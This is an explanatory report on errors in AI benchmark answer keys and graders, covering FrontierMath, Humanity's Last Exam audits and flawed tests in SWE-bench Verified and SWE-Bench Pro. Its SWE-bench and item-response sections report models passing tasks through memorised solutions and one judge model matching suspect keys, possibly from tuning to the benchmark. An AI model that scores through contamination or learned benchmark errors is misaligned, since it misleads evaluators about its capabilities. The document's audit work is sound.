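Reviewers in the second round looked at the first round's feedback while grading, so their verdicts were less independent. If an earlier reviewer had called a question excellent, the next one started from that opinion. This is a sensible way to pick the most interesting questions from a large pool, but hiding the earlier comments until the second reviewer had reached a verdict would have been better for detecting wrong answers. The organisers ran the fuller checks, in which people solved the questions, only after assembling the dataset.

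### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42%

FrontierMath had far fewer questions, and mathematicians to check them, yet a larger share of its problems turned out to have errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop the version that Besiroglu and colleagues announced in November 2024. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many contributors didn't know the details of OpenAI's involvement.

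Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A second round of reviews on a random subsample found errors that needed correcting in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this with the error rates of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, and promised more expert review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

About four months later, a reader noticed that the first public example, a problem about Artin's conjecture on primitive roots, made no sense as written. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the reader, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, says that the error took five minutes to spot and that apparently nobody had reported it before. The problem's author replied that one formula was nonsensical but that calling the whole problem nonsense went too far. Epoch AI then fixed the formula. Some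 models had apparently reached approximately correct answers, so they seemed to have inferred the intended problem.

The reviewers may have done the same thing. A mathematician who knows the conjecture and has the solution at hand can easily read the intended formula in place of the printed one. The episode also weakens a common argument for publishing sample questions, which is that outsiders will check them. Many people may look at a famous benchmark's examples to judge their difficulty without reading any closely enough to find a mistake.

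The estimates of FrontierMath's error rate then changed as follows.

| Date | Basis | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random subsample | About 5% |
| October 2025 | Errors known but not yet corrected | 2% |
| October 2025 | Conservative assumption | 10% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged in an AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed in version 2 | 42% |

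The October 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), which gives the original estimate as 7%, slightly above the 1 in 20 in the announcement. It treats fatal ambiguities in the problem statement and faults in the answer key or the answer-checking program as errors.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed that its AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. In Version 2, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). This is a larger share than it flagged in May, perhaps because the reviewers later found more errors or because the final count includes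 less serious ones.

Tier 4 had errors in 38% of its problems, compared with 43% in the lower tiers, but its errors were much harder to repair. Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the other tiers. That leaves 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### Why the early estimates were so low

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". The release notes for version 2 give the number of corrections but not the causes, so any explanation of how reviewers missed the errors has to be based on the published figures.

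Bad luck in choosing the subsample is unlikely to explain the result. Suppose the second reviewers checked only 20 problems and found one error. If 42% of all the problems were faulty, the chance of a random 20 containing at most one faulty problem would be about 1 in 3,500. The reviewers must have missed errors in the problems they checked, unless the early problems had far fewer errors than the later ones or the two reviews defined errors very differently.

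The error rate a review finds is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors the reviewers detect. If the true rate was 42% and the second reviewers found 5%, they detected about one error in eight. That is low for expert mathematicians, but believable if they were following the author's solution. In an argument that takes hours to construct, a missed case or an off-by-one count leaves nearly every line looking right. It is unclear from the announcement whether the second reviewers solved the problems blind. Either way, the 1 in 20 counted only the errors they noticed, and Besiroglu and colleagues presented it without allowing for any they missed.

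The 2% figure from October 2025 has the same weakness, more obviously. Epoch AI collected errors as it found them, so the figure depended on how hard people looked. The 10% assumption was meant to be cautious but was too low by a factor of four.

Models were also little help at first. None of the six that Epoch AI tested in 2024 solved more than 2% of the problems, and when a model fails almost everything, its failure on one problem is no reason to suspect the key. By 2026 the best models could solve most of the problems, which made them cheap blind solvers. They are especially useful on FrontierMath because its problems have answers that are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, which a guess would match less than 1% of the time. Two models that reach the same answer have therefore probably done much the same mathematics. If that answer differs from the key, either the key is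 wrong or the models share a mistake or a misreading, and an expert should find out which.

The recent MMLU check reported by EconoTimes used agreement in this way, with four models from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On four-option questions, models can agree by chance or because they pick the same plausible wrong option, so agreement should be a stronger signal on FrontierMath.

### What the errors did to the scores

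The low estimate affected how people interpreted the models' failures. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs from many models on the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Of the 290 problems, 165 (57%) had been solved at least once. Epoch AI extrapolated from the slow rate of new solutions and guessed that even unlimited runs would solve less than 70%. After subtracting 10% for errors from the remaining 30% or so, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

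The later count makes that conclusion doubtful. The pooled runs had left 43% of the problems unsolved, and version 2 corrected or removed 43% of the problems in these tiers. The two groups can't be identical, because models sometimes solve a misprinted problem by guessing the intended question. But the answers are very hard to match by luck, so the overlap is probably large, and many of the problems that looked too hard may have had wrong keys. To check its extrapolation, Epoch AI had given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. GPT-5 solved none of them, which would be expected if the problems were too hard for it or if their keys were wrong.

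These errors also limited scores on the original benchmark to 57% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 62% on Tier 4, assuming models never matched the answer key on a faulty problem. On that assumption, a model that scored 40% on the original Tier 4 solved 20 of the 31 sound problems, or 65%.

Epoch AI reported that scores were higher across the board on version 2, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Both results make sense if the faulty problems had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. At the launch of version 2, Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. It missed five problems on Tier 4, so the corrections revealed that the benchmark was close to saturation, with very little room for later models to improve.

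### What a second review adds

An imperfect review can halve the error rate. In the hard set from the 10,000-item pool, 485 of the 1,910 questions (25%) have a wrong key. If a review removes 60% of these and mistakenly removes 5% of the sound questions, 194 of the remaining 1,548 questions (12.5%) have a wrong key.

A second review that is equally good and independent of the first removes 60% of the remaining wrong keys, lowering the error rate to 5.7%. A third such review would lower it to 2.5%. The builder loses about 200 sound questions over the three rounds, which seems acceptable.

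Reviewers are rarely independent, though. They may have learned the same outdated fact, or may all accept a wrong solution because it reads well. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 30% of the wrong keys and catches six-sevenths of the rest. The first review still removes 60% of the wrong keys, so a builder who looked only at its results couldn't tell whether the reviewers were independent.

| Reviews | Error rate, independent reviewers | Error rate, shared blind spots |
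|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 10.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 10.7% |

When reviewers share blind spots, the third review makes the set slightly worse. Almost all the remaining wrong answer keys are ones no reviewer can detect, and the review still discards 5% of the sound questions.

The second review should therefore work differently from the first. If the first reviewer read the author's solution, the second should solve the question blind, compute the answer numerically, or search the literature. A model can serve as one of the reviewers, because its mistakes are likely to differ from those of a mathematician following a colleague's argument. In FrontierMath, a second round of expert review found errors in 5% of the problems it covered, and the later AI-assisted review flagged about a third. Experts still have to settle the disagreements, since a model that rejects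 the answer key may be wrong.

Two reviews of the same questions can also give a better estimate of the total number of errors, by a method that biologists use to count animals. If the reviewers work independently, the total is roughly the number the first finds times the number the second finds, divided by the number both find. In the hard set, each reviewer would find 291 of the 485 wrong keys, with about 175 in common, which gives an estimate of 484. With the shared blind spots from the table, they would have 249 in common and the estimate would be only 340, which is too low but still closer than either reviewer's own count of 291.

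A builder can measure the detection rate more directly by planting errors. If the builder alters the answer keys of 40 questions already known to be sound and the reviewers catch 24, their detection rate is about 60%, and dividing the number of genuine errors they report by 0.6 gives an estimate of the total. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including plausible solutions that lead to the wrong answer. A mistyped number is much easier to catch than a subtle mistake in a proof, so a test made up of typing errors would overstate the reviewers' detection rate.

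## Auditing a published question set: Humanity's Last Exam

Once a benchmark is public, outsiders can check its answer key. FutureHouse reported that published research contradicts 29% of the answers in two subjects of Humanity's Last Exam. The organisers' reviewers disputed about 15% of the public set, and a team at Alibaba accepted only 27% of the questions unchanged. Each audit counted something different, so these figures conflict less than they seem to.

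### FutureHouse searches the literature

In July 2025, FutureHouse examined 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. An AI agent searched published research for evidence on the answers, and human experts checked its work. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the questions have answers that conflict with published research, with a stated margin of 3.7 points.

The 3.7-point margin probably understates the uncertainty. It equals one standard error for a sample of about 150 questions, which suggests that the estimate rests on fewer than 321. The 95% range would then run from about 22% to 36%. FutureHouse also classed answers as "nuanced" when the evidence neither clearly supported nor clearly contradicted them. The 29% excludes those answers, though some of their questions may be poor too.

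One disputed question is about how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after opening. Pharmacy standards set such limits, and they distinguish vials with rubber stoppers from glass ampules, which can't be resealed. An answer key that applied the vial limit to an ampule would be wrong, even though the limit comes from a real rule. A reviewer with five minutes could easily accept that answer, but someone who looks up the standard can settle the matter.

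A search is less decisive when studies disagree, because a paper that contradicts the answer key may itself be wrong.

### The organisers' own estimates

Phan and colleagues had already audited two samples of 300 questions before release. Reviewers from leading research universities raised objections, and the question writers could reply. Imprecise questions in the first sample tended to be open-ended, rely on rounded numbers, or come from writers with low acceptance rates. The organisers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam, then drew the second sample, where the disagreement rate was 15.4%. With 300 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 20%.

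After FutureHouse published its audit, the organisers reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. This review produced the 18% figure after discussion, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. Phan and colleagues consider the one-dissenter rule close to FutureHouse's method, and 25% is well within FutureHouse's range. The two groups therefore seem to agree on how often an expert objects to an answer in these subjects, but they disagree about how many of the objections are valid.

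A disagreement rate also misses the wrong answers that reviewers accept, and the organisers' instructions may have lowered the rate further. The organisers told reviewers that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who thought no option was strictly right could still approve the official answer. This is reasonable if the model being tested is given the same rule, but the rule doesn't apply to the three-quarters of the exam that isn't multiple-choice.

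### HLE-Verified

In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 public questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on the exam, but the corrections raised the score of the Qwen model they tested about as much as its rivals' scores.

The auditors judged the question, the answer and the author's rationale separately. Outside experts first gave a verdict on each part. Several AI models then attempted each question eight times, and software compared their answers with the key. Finally, Alibaba's experts weighed this evidence. They accepted a question unchanged only if they had positive grounds for believing both the question and the answer were sound, and 668 questions (27%) met that standard.

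A second stage was meant to repair the others without altering what they test. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated more, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The remaining 689 (28%) are "uncertain", for instance because experts disagreed or because the team lacked the knowledge to decide. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so many questions in engineering and the humanities are uncertain because of who was available to check them.

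The other 73% of questions, which are either revised or uncertain, do not all have wrong answers. An uncertain question may have a correct answer key. A revised question may have needed changes only to its rationale, which the tested model never sees and the grader never uses.

The published scores can be used to estimate how many revisions could affect a score. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and separately on those where they had changed the question or the answer.

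| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If only the changed questions affect the total, the gain on all questions equals the gain on the changed ones multiplied by their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, so the changed questions make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation gives about 26% for five of the seven models in the full results, and 24% and 29% for the other two. This means that about 560 of the roughly 2,150 text-only questions had their wording or answer changed.

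Even this 26% includes defects other than wrong answer keys. In computer science, 95% of the defects in question statements involved notation or terminology, and a capable reader can often understand the question despite them. Most answer defects, however, were incorrect answers, with the share ranging from 71% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

According to the paper's abstract, scores rose by an average of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. The gain on the changed questions is so large partly because the auditors picked them for their faults, so scores on them had been unusually low.

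The corrections also reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 45 to 36 on all questions and from 63 to 28 on the changed ones. Some of the model's apparent overconfidence had been justified confidence in correct answers that the original key marked wrong.

### An acceptance rate of exactly 1

One correction in HLE-Verified shows how much can depend on the way an auditor reads a question. It concerns speculative decoding, a technique for making a language model write faster. A draft model, usually small and quick, proposes the next word or word fragment. The larger target model then checks the proposal and accepts it with probability

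min(1, P_target/P_draft)

where each P is the probability that the model gives to the proposed word. If the draft model gives a word 60% and the target model gives it 45%, the target accepts it three times out of four. If the target gives the word 60% or more, it always accepts.

The question describes a sanity check in which the same model both drafts and checks, and asks for the expected acceptance rate. The two probabilities are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the model accepts every proposal. But the original key said "less than 1". Its author reasoned that graphics chips use different routines for drafting and checking, which differ slightly in how they round numbers. If the draft run gives a word a probability of 60.00% and the checking run gives it 59.99%, the acceptance probability is 0.9998.

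Zhai and colleagues changed the key to "exactly 1", arguing that the original answer confused a property of the algorithm with a side effect of the hardware. They are right about the algorithm, but the effect the original author described is real, and a programmer who runs this check may well see a rate just below 1. The exam's organisers invited questions based on hands-on experience, and this looks like one of them.

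The question didn't specify whether it was about the mathematics or a program running on a chip. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" would have made the new key clearly correct, and mentioning the hardware effect would have made the old one defensible. Changing only the key leaves the question ambiguous and shifts credit to models that give the textbook answer.

### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Questions checked | What it counted | Treatment of doubtful cases | Result |
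|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers that published evidence contradicts | Separate "nuanced" class | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues, general | Second sample of 300 | Expert disagreement after authors replied | Discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues, targeted | Biology, chemistry and health | The same, with several reviewers | Discussion, or one dissenter is enough | 18% or 25% |
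| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Questions not shown to be sound | Separate "uncertain" class | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

The choice of subject matters, because experts disagree more in health and medicine than in most other fields, but the burden of proof matters more. The organisers' audit kept a question unless an objection survived its author's reply, while HLE-Verified passed a question only if experts found positive evidence for it. An obscure question that nobody can confirm or refute therefore passes the organisers' audit but is classed as uncertain in HLE-Verified.

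The most comparable figures are probably the organisers' 15.4% and the 26% of text-only questions that Zhai and colleagues changed. The organisers had a reason to want a low number, and their reviewers must have missed some errors. The 26% is too high as a count of wrong answers because it includes repairs to notation. The share of questions with a fault serious enough to get a correct answer marked wrong is probably between the two. The much higher rate that physicists found can't be extended to the whole exam, because they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed every time.

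### How models help to find faulty questions

Checking 2,500 expert questions by hand is slow, so auditors use models to decide which to check first. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* introduced "platinum" benchmarks, which are older test sets cleaned so thoroughly that a perfect score should be possible. The researchers reviewed the questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, correcting wrong answer keys and deleting badly written questions. They deleted 352 of the 600 questions in one benchmark about photographs.

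*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* also distinguishes two patterns of disagreement. If the question is clear but the key is wrong, the models should agree on an answer that differs from the key. If the question is ambiguous, they should give several different answers. On the train question, a mistyped key would produce the first pattern, and an unstated time zone would produce the second.

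The best model in the table above failed about 60% of Humanity's Last Exam, so inspecting every question that any model misses would mean inspecting nearly all of them. An auditor needs a narrower signal, such as confident failure, where a model is sure of an answer that the grader rejects. Confident failure was useless as a signal when the exam came out, because the models of the time were confident about almost everything. GPT-4o, for example, had a calibration error of 89.

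It works better with newer models. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence on them rose by 2 to 11 points, so the missing information had apparently been lowering it. A wrong answer key doesn't lower confidence, because the model isn't shown the key. High confidence in a rejected answer therefore suggests that the key is wrong, while low confidence with scattered answers suggests that the question is either faulty or really difficult.

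A third signal is that stronger models miss a question more often than weaker ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* turns this into a statistical test. For each question, it models the chance that a model matches the key as

c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with ability θ, difficulty b and slope a, but it runs from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones instead of from 0 to 1. On a sound four-option question, it should rise from about 25% towards 100%. If the key is wrong, weak models still sometimes match it by guessing, but strong models choose the correct option and the curve falls towards zero. The test fits the curve with d fixed at 1 and again with d fixed at 0, and flags the question if d = 0 fits better.

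The researchers applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%, so most of the benefit comes from using the strongest models' answers. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-5.4 is likely to agree with other strong models.

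The test would be hard to use on Humanity's Last Exam because it needs results from many models. Its precision on the first 100 flagged questions fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven. Stanford's AIMS lab publishes results from 19 models on 1,792 of the exam's questions, but 61% of the entries are missing, which leaves about seven results per question. Most of the questions also ask for a written answer, and weak models almost never match a wrong key by luck on such questions, so the curve starts near zero and can barely fall. A question with a wrong key then looks the same as one that is too hard for every model, and an auditor has to compare the actual answers.

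### When models correct the key

Using a model to choose which questions to check is fairly safe, but using it to choose the new key is riskier, because different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% expected by chance. Some of these shared "mistakes" may be correct answers to questions with a wrong key, but probably not most.

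Replacing the key whenever two models agree on a different answer can create more errors than it fixes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions have a wrong key. Each model gets 20% of the questions wrong. Both are wrong on 10%, and in 70% of those cases they choose the same wrong option. They will agree on a wrong answer for about 67 of the 950 questions with a correct key, and on the right answer for about 35 of the 50 with a wrong key. An auditor who followed this rule would therefore fix about 35 errors and create about 67.

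If two models were each wrong on only 2% of the questions, and both wrong on 1%, the same rule would fix about 49 errors and create 7. This helps explain why agreement among models worked so well in the recent MMLU check, where the questions were easy for the models. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, were chosen because models got them wrong.

Unanimous answers to medical questions are also wrong more often when the questions are harder. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed on more than half of the questions in each of three medical question sets, and 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a set written for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the models to play devil's advocate reversed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them retrieved evidence against the answer reversed 14% to 27% of the wrong ones and only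 3% to 6% of the correct ones. An auditor who wants a second opinion from a model should therefore give it new evidence, such as the results of a literature search.

The scores from HLE-Verified fit this concern, though they don't prove it. GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions and 52% on the corrected ones, while Grok 4.1 scored about 24% and 43%. The corrected questions were easier for both models, especially for Grok 4.1, the weaker one.

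Error enrichment could produce this pattern, because an easy question that survived only because its key was wrong becomes easy again once the key is corrected. The unchanged group also includes the uncertain questions, some of which presumably still have wrong keys. But the scores would look similar if the repairs had moved some keys towards the answers models tend to give. One of the models that proposed repairs saw earlier models' responses alongside the question and the official answer. Experts made the final choice, and under the team's rules agreement among models doesn't prove an answer correct, but an expert who has just read a fluent argument for one answer is no longer judging blind.

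Experts could solve a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer or either answer key, which would show how large the problem is. Models that review the key can also make the opposite error and accept wrong labels. In Guo's study of image benchmarks, two model judges found about two-thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in part of ImageNet-Hard, but almost none of those in ImageNet-A.

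### The errors that models pass

An auditor who checks only the questions a model failed will miss those where the model's answer matched an incorrect answer key. Correcting only the failures therefore inflates the model's score.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions marked right. On 50 of the questions marked wrong, its answer was correct and the key was wrong. On 30 of those marked right, it gave the same wrong answer as the key. Correcting the 50 raises its score from 40% to 45%. Correcting the other 30 as well lowers it to 42%, so an audit that checked only the questions marked wrong would overstate the model's score by three points.

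Partial audits of this kind are common. *Beyond Accuracy* reviewed the answer keys of its statistics exams only for questions that at most one model had answered correctly. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) ran three checks; the earlier ones covered every question, but the last sent authors only the questions that no model had solved. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on an Arabic-centred model, describes an audit of fifteen benchmark sets and acknowledges that it can't detect a defect in a question that all the selected models answer correctly. The platinum researchers also call their error counts a lower bound.

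The blind spot can also pass from one study to the next. Truong et al. tested their methods for finding bad questions on the platinum project's list of 88 invalid questions among 997 from GSM8K. No single method found all 88. The list came from checking questions that at least one model had missed, so the test doesn't show whether the methods can find wrong answer keys that every model matched.

MMLU gives a rough idea of how many wrong answer keys an auditor would miss by flagging only the questions where every model disagrees with the key. According to EconoTimes, an earlier expert review had corrected the keys to 85 of the questions in the recent check. All twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those, so the auditor would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

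Correcting only the questions that models fail also favors a model that has learned the benchmark's errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one model, built to rate other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on preference tests, while similar models agreed with 38%. The researchers suspect contamination or tuning to the benchmark but can't tell which. An audit of that model's failures would leave in place nearly all the points it gained by matching wrong keys.

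The remedy is to also audit questions that models passed. In the 1,000-question example, checking all 600 failures at GPQA's rate of $50 each would cost $30,000. Checking a random 100 of the 400 passes would add $5,000. If 7 or 8 of those 100 have a wrong answer key, then about 30 of the 400 probably do, with a standard error of about 9. This changes the estimated gain from a precise but misleading five points to two points, give or take about one.

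Different models pass different questions, so a benchmark builder who wants to correct several models' scores should group the questions by how many models passed them, audit a random sample from every group, and weight each group's results by the group's size. The sample can be larger in groups where errors are likely, as long as no group is left out.

The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal, which used a model to check the answer keys, found no faults in the 60 questions that every model had solved. With a sample this small, the true fault rate for such questions could still be as high as about 5%.

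*HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict a fictional character's decisions, used people for this check, on a sample of 176 questions, two for every combination of character and stage of life. Three experts who had not helped build the test answered the questions without seeing the key. All three matched the key on 157 questions, and two of the three matched it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and kept every key. Because the sample didn't depend on what any model had answered, the check could have exposed a wrong key even if every model had given the same wrong answer.

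## When the automatic grader rejects correct work

A model can solve a clearly written item and still fail it if the grader accepts only one form of a correct answer. Audits in 2026 found this fault in many tasks from two widely used programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It also occurs in mathematics benchmarks where a second model grades the answers.

### Hidden tests as an answer key

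SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A developer had already resolved the issue with a pull request, a set of proposed code changes, which included both the fix and new tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch.

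The grader then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set pass before and after the original fix, so they show whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both sets.

These tests serve as the answer key. The train question has one correct number, but many different programs can fix the same bug, so the tests should accept all of them and reject everything else. They often don't, because a developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix. Suppose someone reports that a timetable program gives the wrong length for journeys past midnight, and the hidden test calls `minutes_between`, a function added by the original developer. A model could make the program print 95 for our train and still fail because it gave its own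 function another name.

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks when it built SWE-bench Verified with the makers of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and one reviewer's serious objection was enough to drop a task. In one task, the issue described a function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words that the project's developers had agreed on while discussing the fix. Reviewers objected to the tests in 61.1% of the tasks. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for this or other reasons and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

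### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

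| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests that enforce one way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of features the description doesn't request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has an overly strict test. The issue is a request for diagrams of a program to show the type of each value, for example "a : String". The original developer did this with a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden test file begins by importing that function, but its name isn't in the issue. If a model produces the right diagrams with a function called anything else, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

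A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, tests features that aren't in its description. The description concerns a bug in a function that solves xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding each x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function missed the solution x = 0 when p divides a. For example, it didn't return 0 for x⁵ = 289 mod 17, although 289 is 17 × 17. A model can fix this bug and still fail, because the tests also cover two other issues that the original pull request resolved.

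The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 struggled with, which should include a higher share of flawed tasks than the full set. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. This is a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the tasks.

### An estimate for all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the share of overly strict tests in the whole benchmark, including tests of unrequested features. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and counted a task as flawed only if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, though these tasks were all fairly clear cases.

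The two models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. They flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, and 85% of the tasks that none had solved. In one flagged task, the issue describes a date form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

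To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Loosening a test lets more patches through even if the test was fair, so they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference supports the flags, but the check isn't independent, because the model that rewrote the tests was also one of the judges.

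If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Some of those patches are probably wrong, so these gains are upper limits.

Hidden tests can also be too weak. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five patches that had passed the original tests were wrong. The first-place submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth. But stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks before the main evaluation because those tests depended on how the original fix behaved.

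Loosening strict tests would raise a top submission's score by at most 12 points, while strengthening weak tests lowered the leader's score by 16.6 points. So although SWE-bench Verified rejects a lot of correct work, it is unclear whether it understates what models can do overall.

### Passing a test that the description doesn't determine

If no model could pass the 117 flagged tasks, the highest possible score on SWE-bench Verified would be 76.6%, but the best model had already reached 80.9%. The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the remaining tasks, so models were somehow supplying details that the descriptions leave out.

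A model can pass tests that check for unstated requirements if it remembers the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests use a setting called `edit_only` in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The description doesn't explicitly ask for this setting, but GPT-5.2 named it in its written reasoning and correctly suggested that it might date from version 4.1. The model apparently knew this from Django's release notes. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

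Contamination can therefore raise scores most on flawed tasks, where skill alone isn't enough. Suppose a benchmark has 418 sound tasks and 82 flawed ones. Model A solves 90% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, so it scores 75%. Model B is worse at programming and solves only 85% of the sound tasks, but it has memorized the solutions to 31 flawed ones, so it scores 77%.

Memorised solutions also hide flawed tests from auditors. OpenAI selected tasks to audit from those that o3 failed, so its engineers would never have seen a flawed task whose solution o3 reliably remembered. This is another reason to treat 16.4% as a minimum.

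A model that passes a flawed test may have memorised the missing detail, but Aggarwal and Hu note that it could also have guessed it or inferred it from the surrounding code. Their judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had found fair, where the tests required details such as a particular list order or an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions passed these, perhaps because most programmers would make the same choices. Use of an unusual name such as `edit_only` is better evidence of memorisation, especially when the model also correctly names the version that introduced it.

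### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the builders chose open-source projects whose licences should discourage companies from training on the code. They also had people add missing requirements to the task descriptions and check that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

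These precautions left many faults in place. In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers formed a judgement on each task before seeing the filter's analysis.

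The agent-assisted review marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set), and the engineers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. Both counts include only tasks that the filter flagged, so they would miss any broken tasks among the other 445.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

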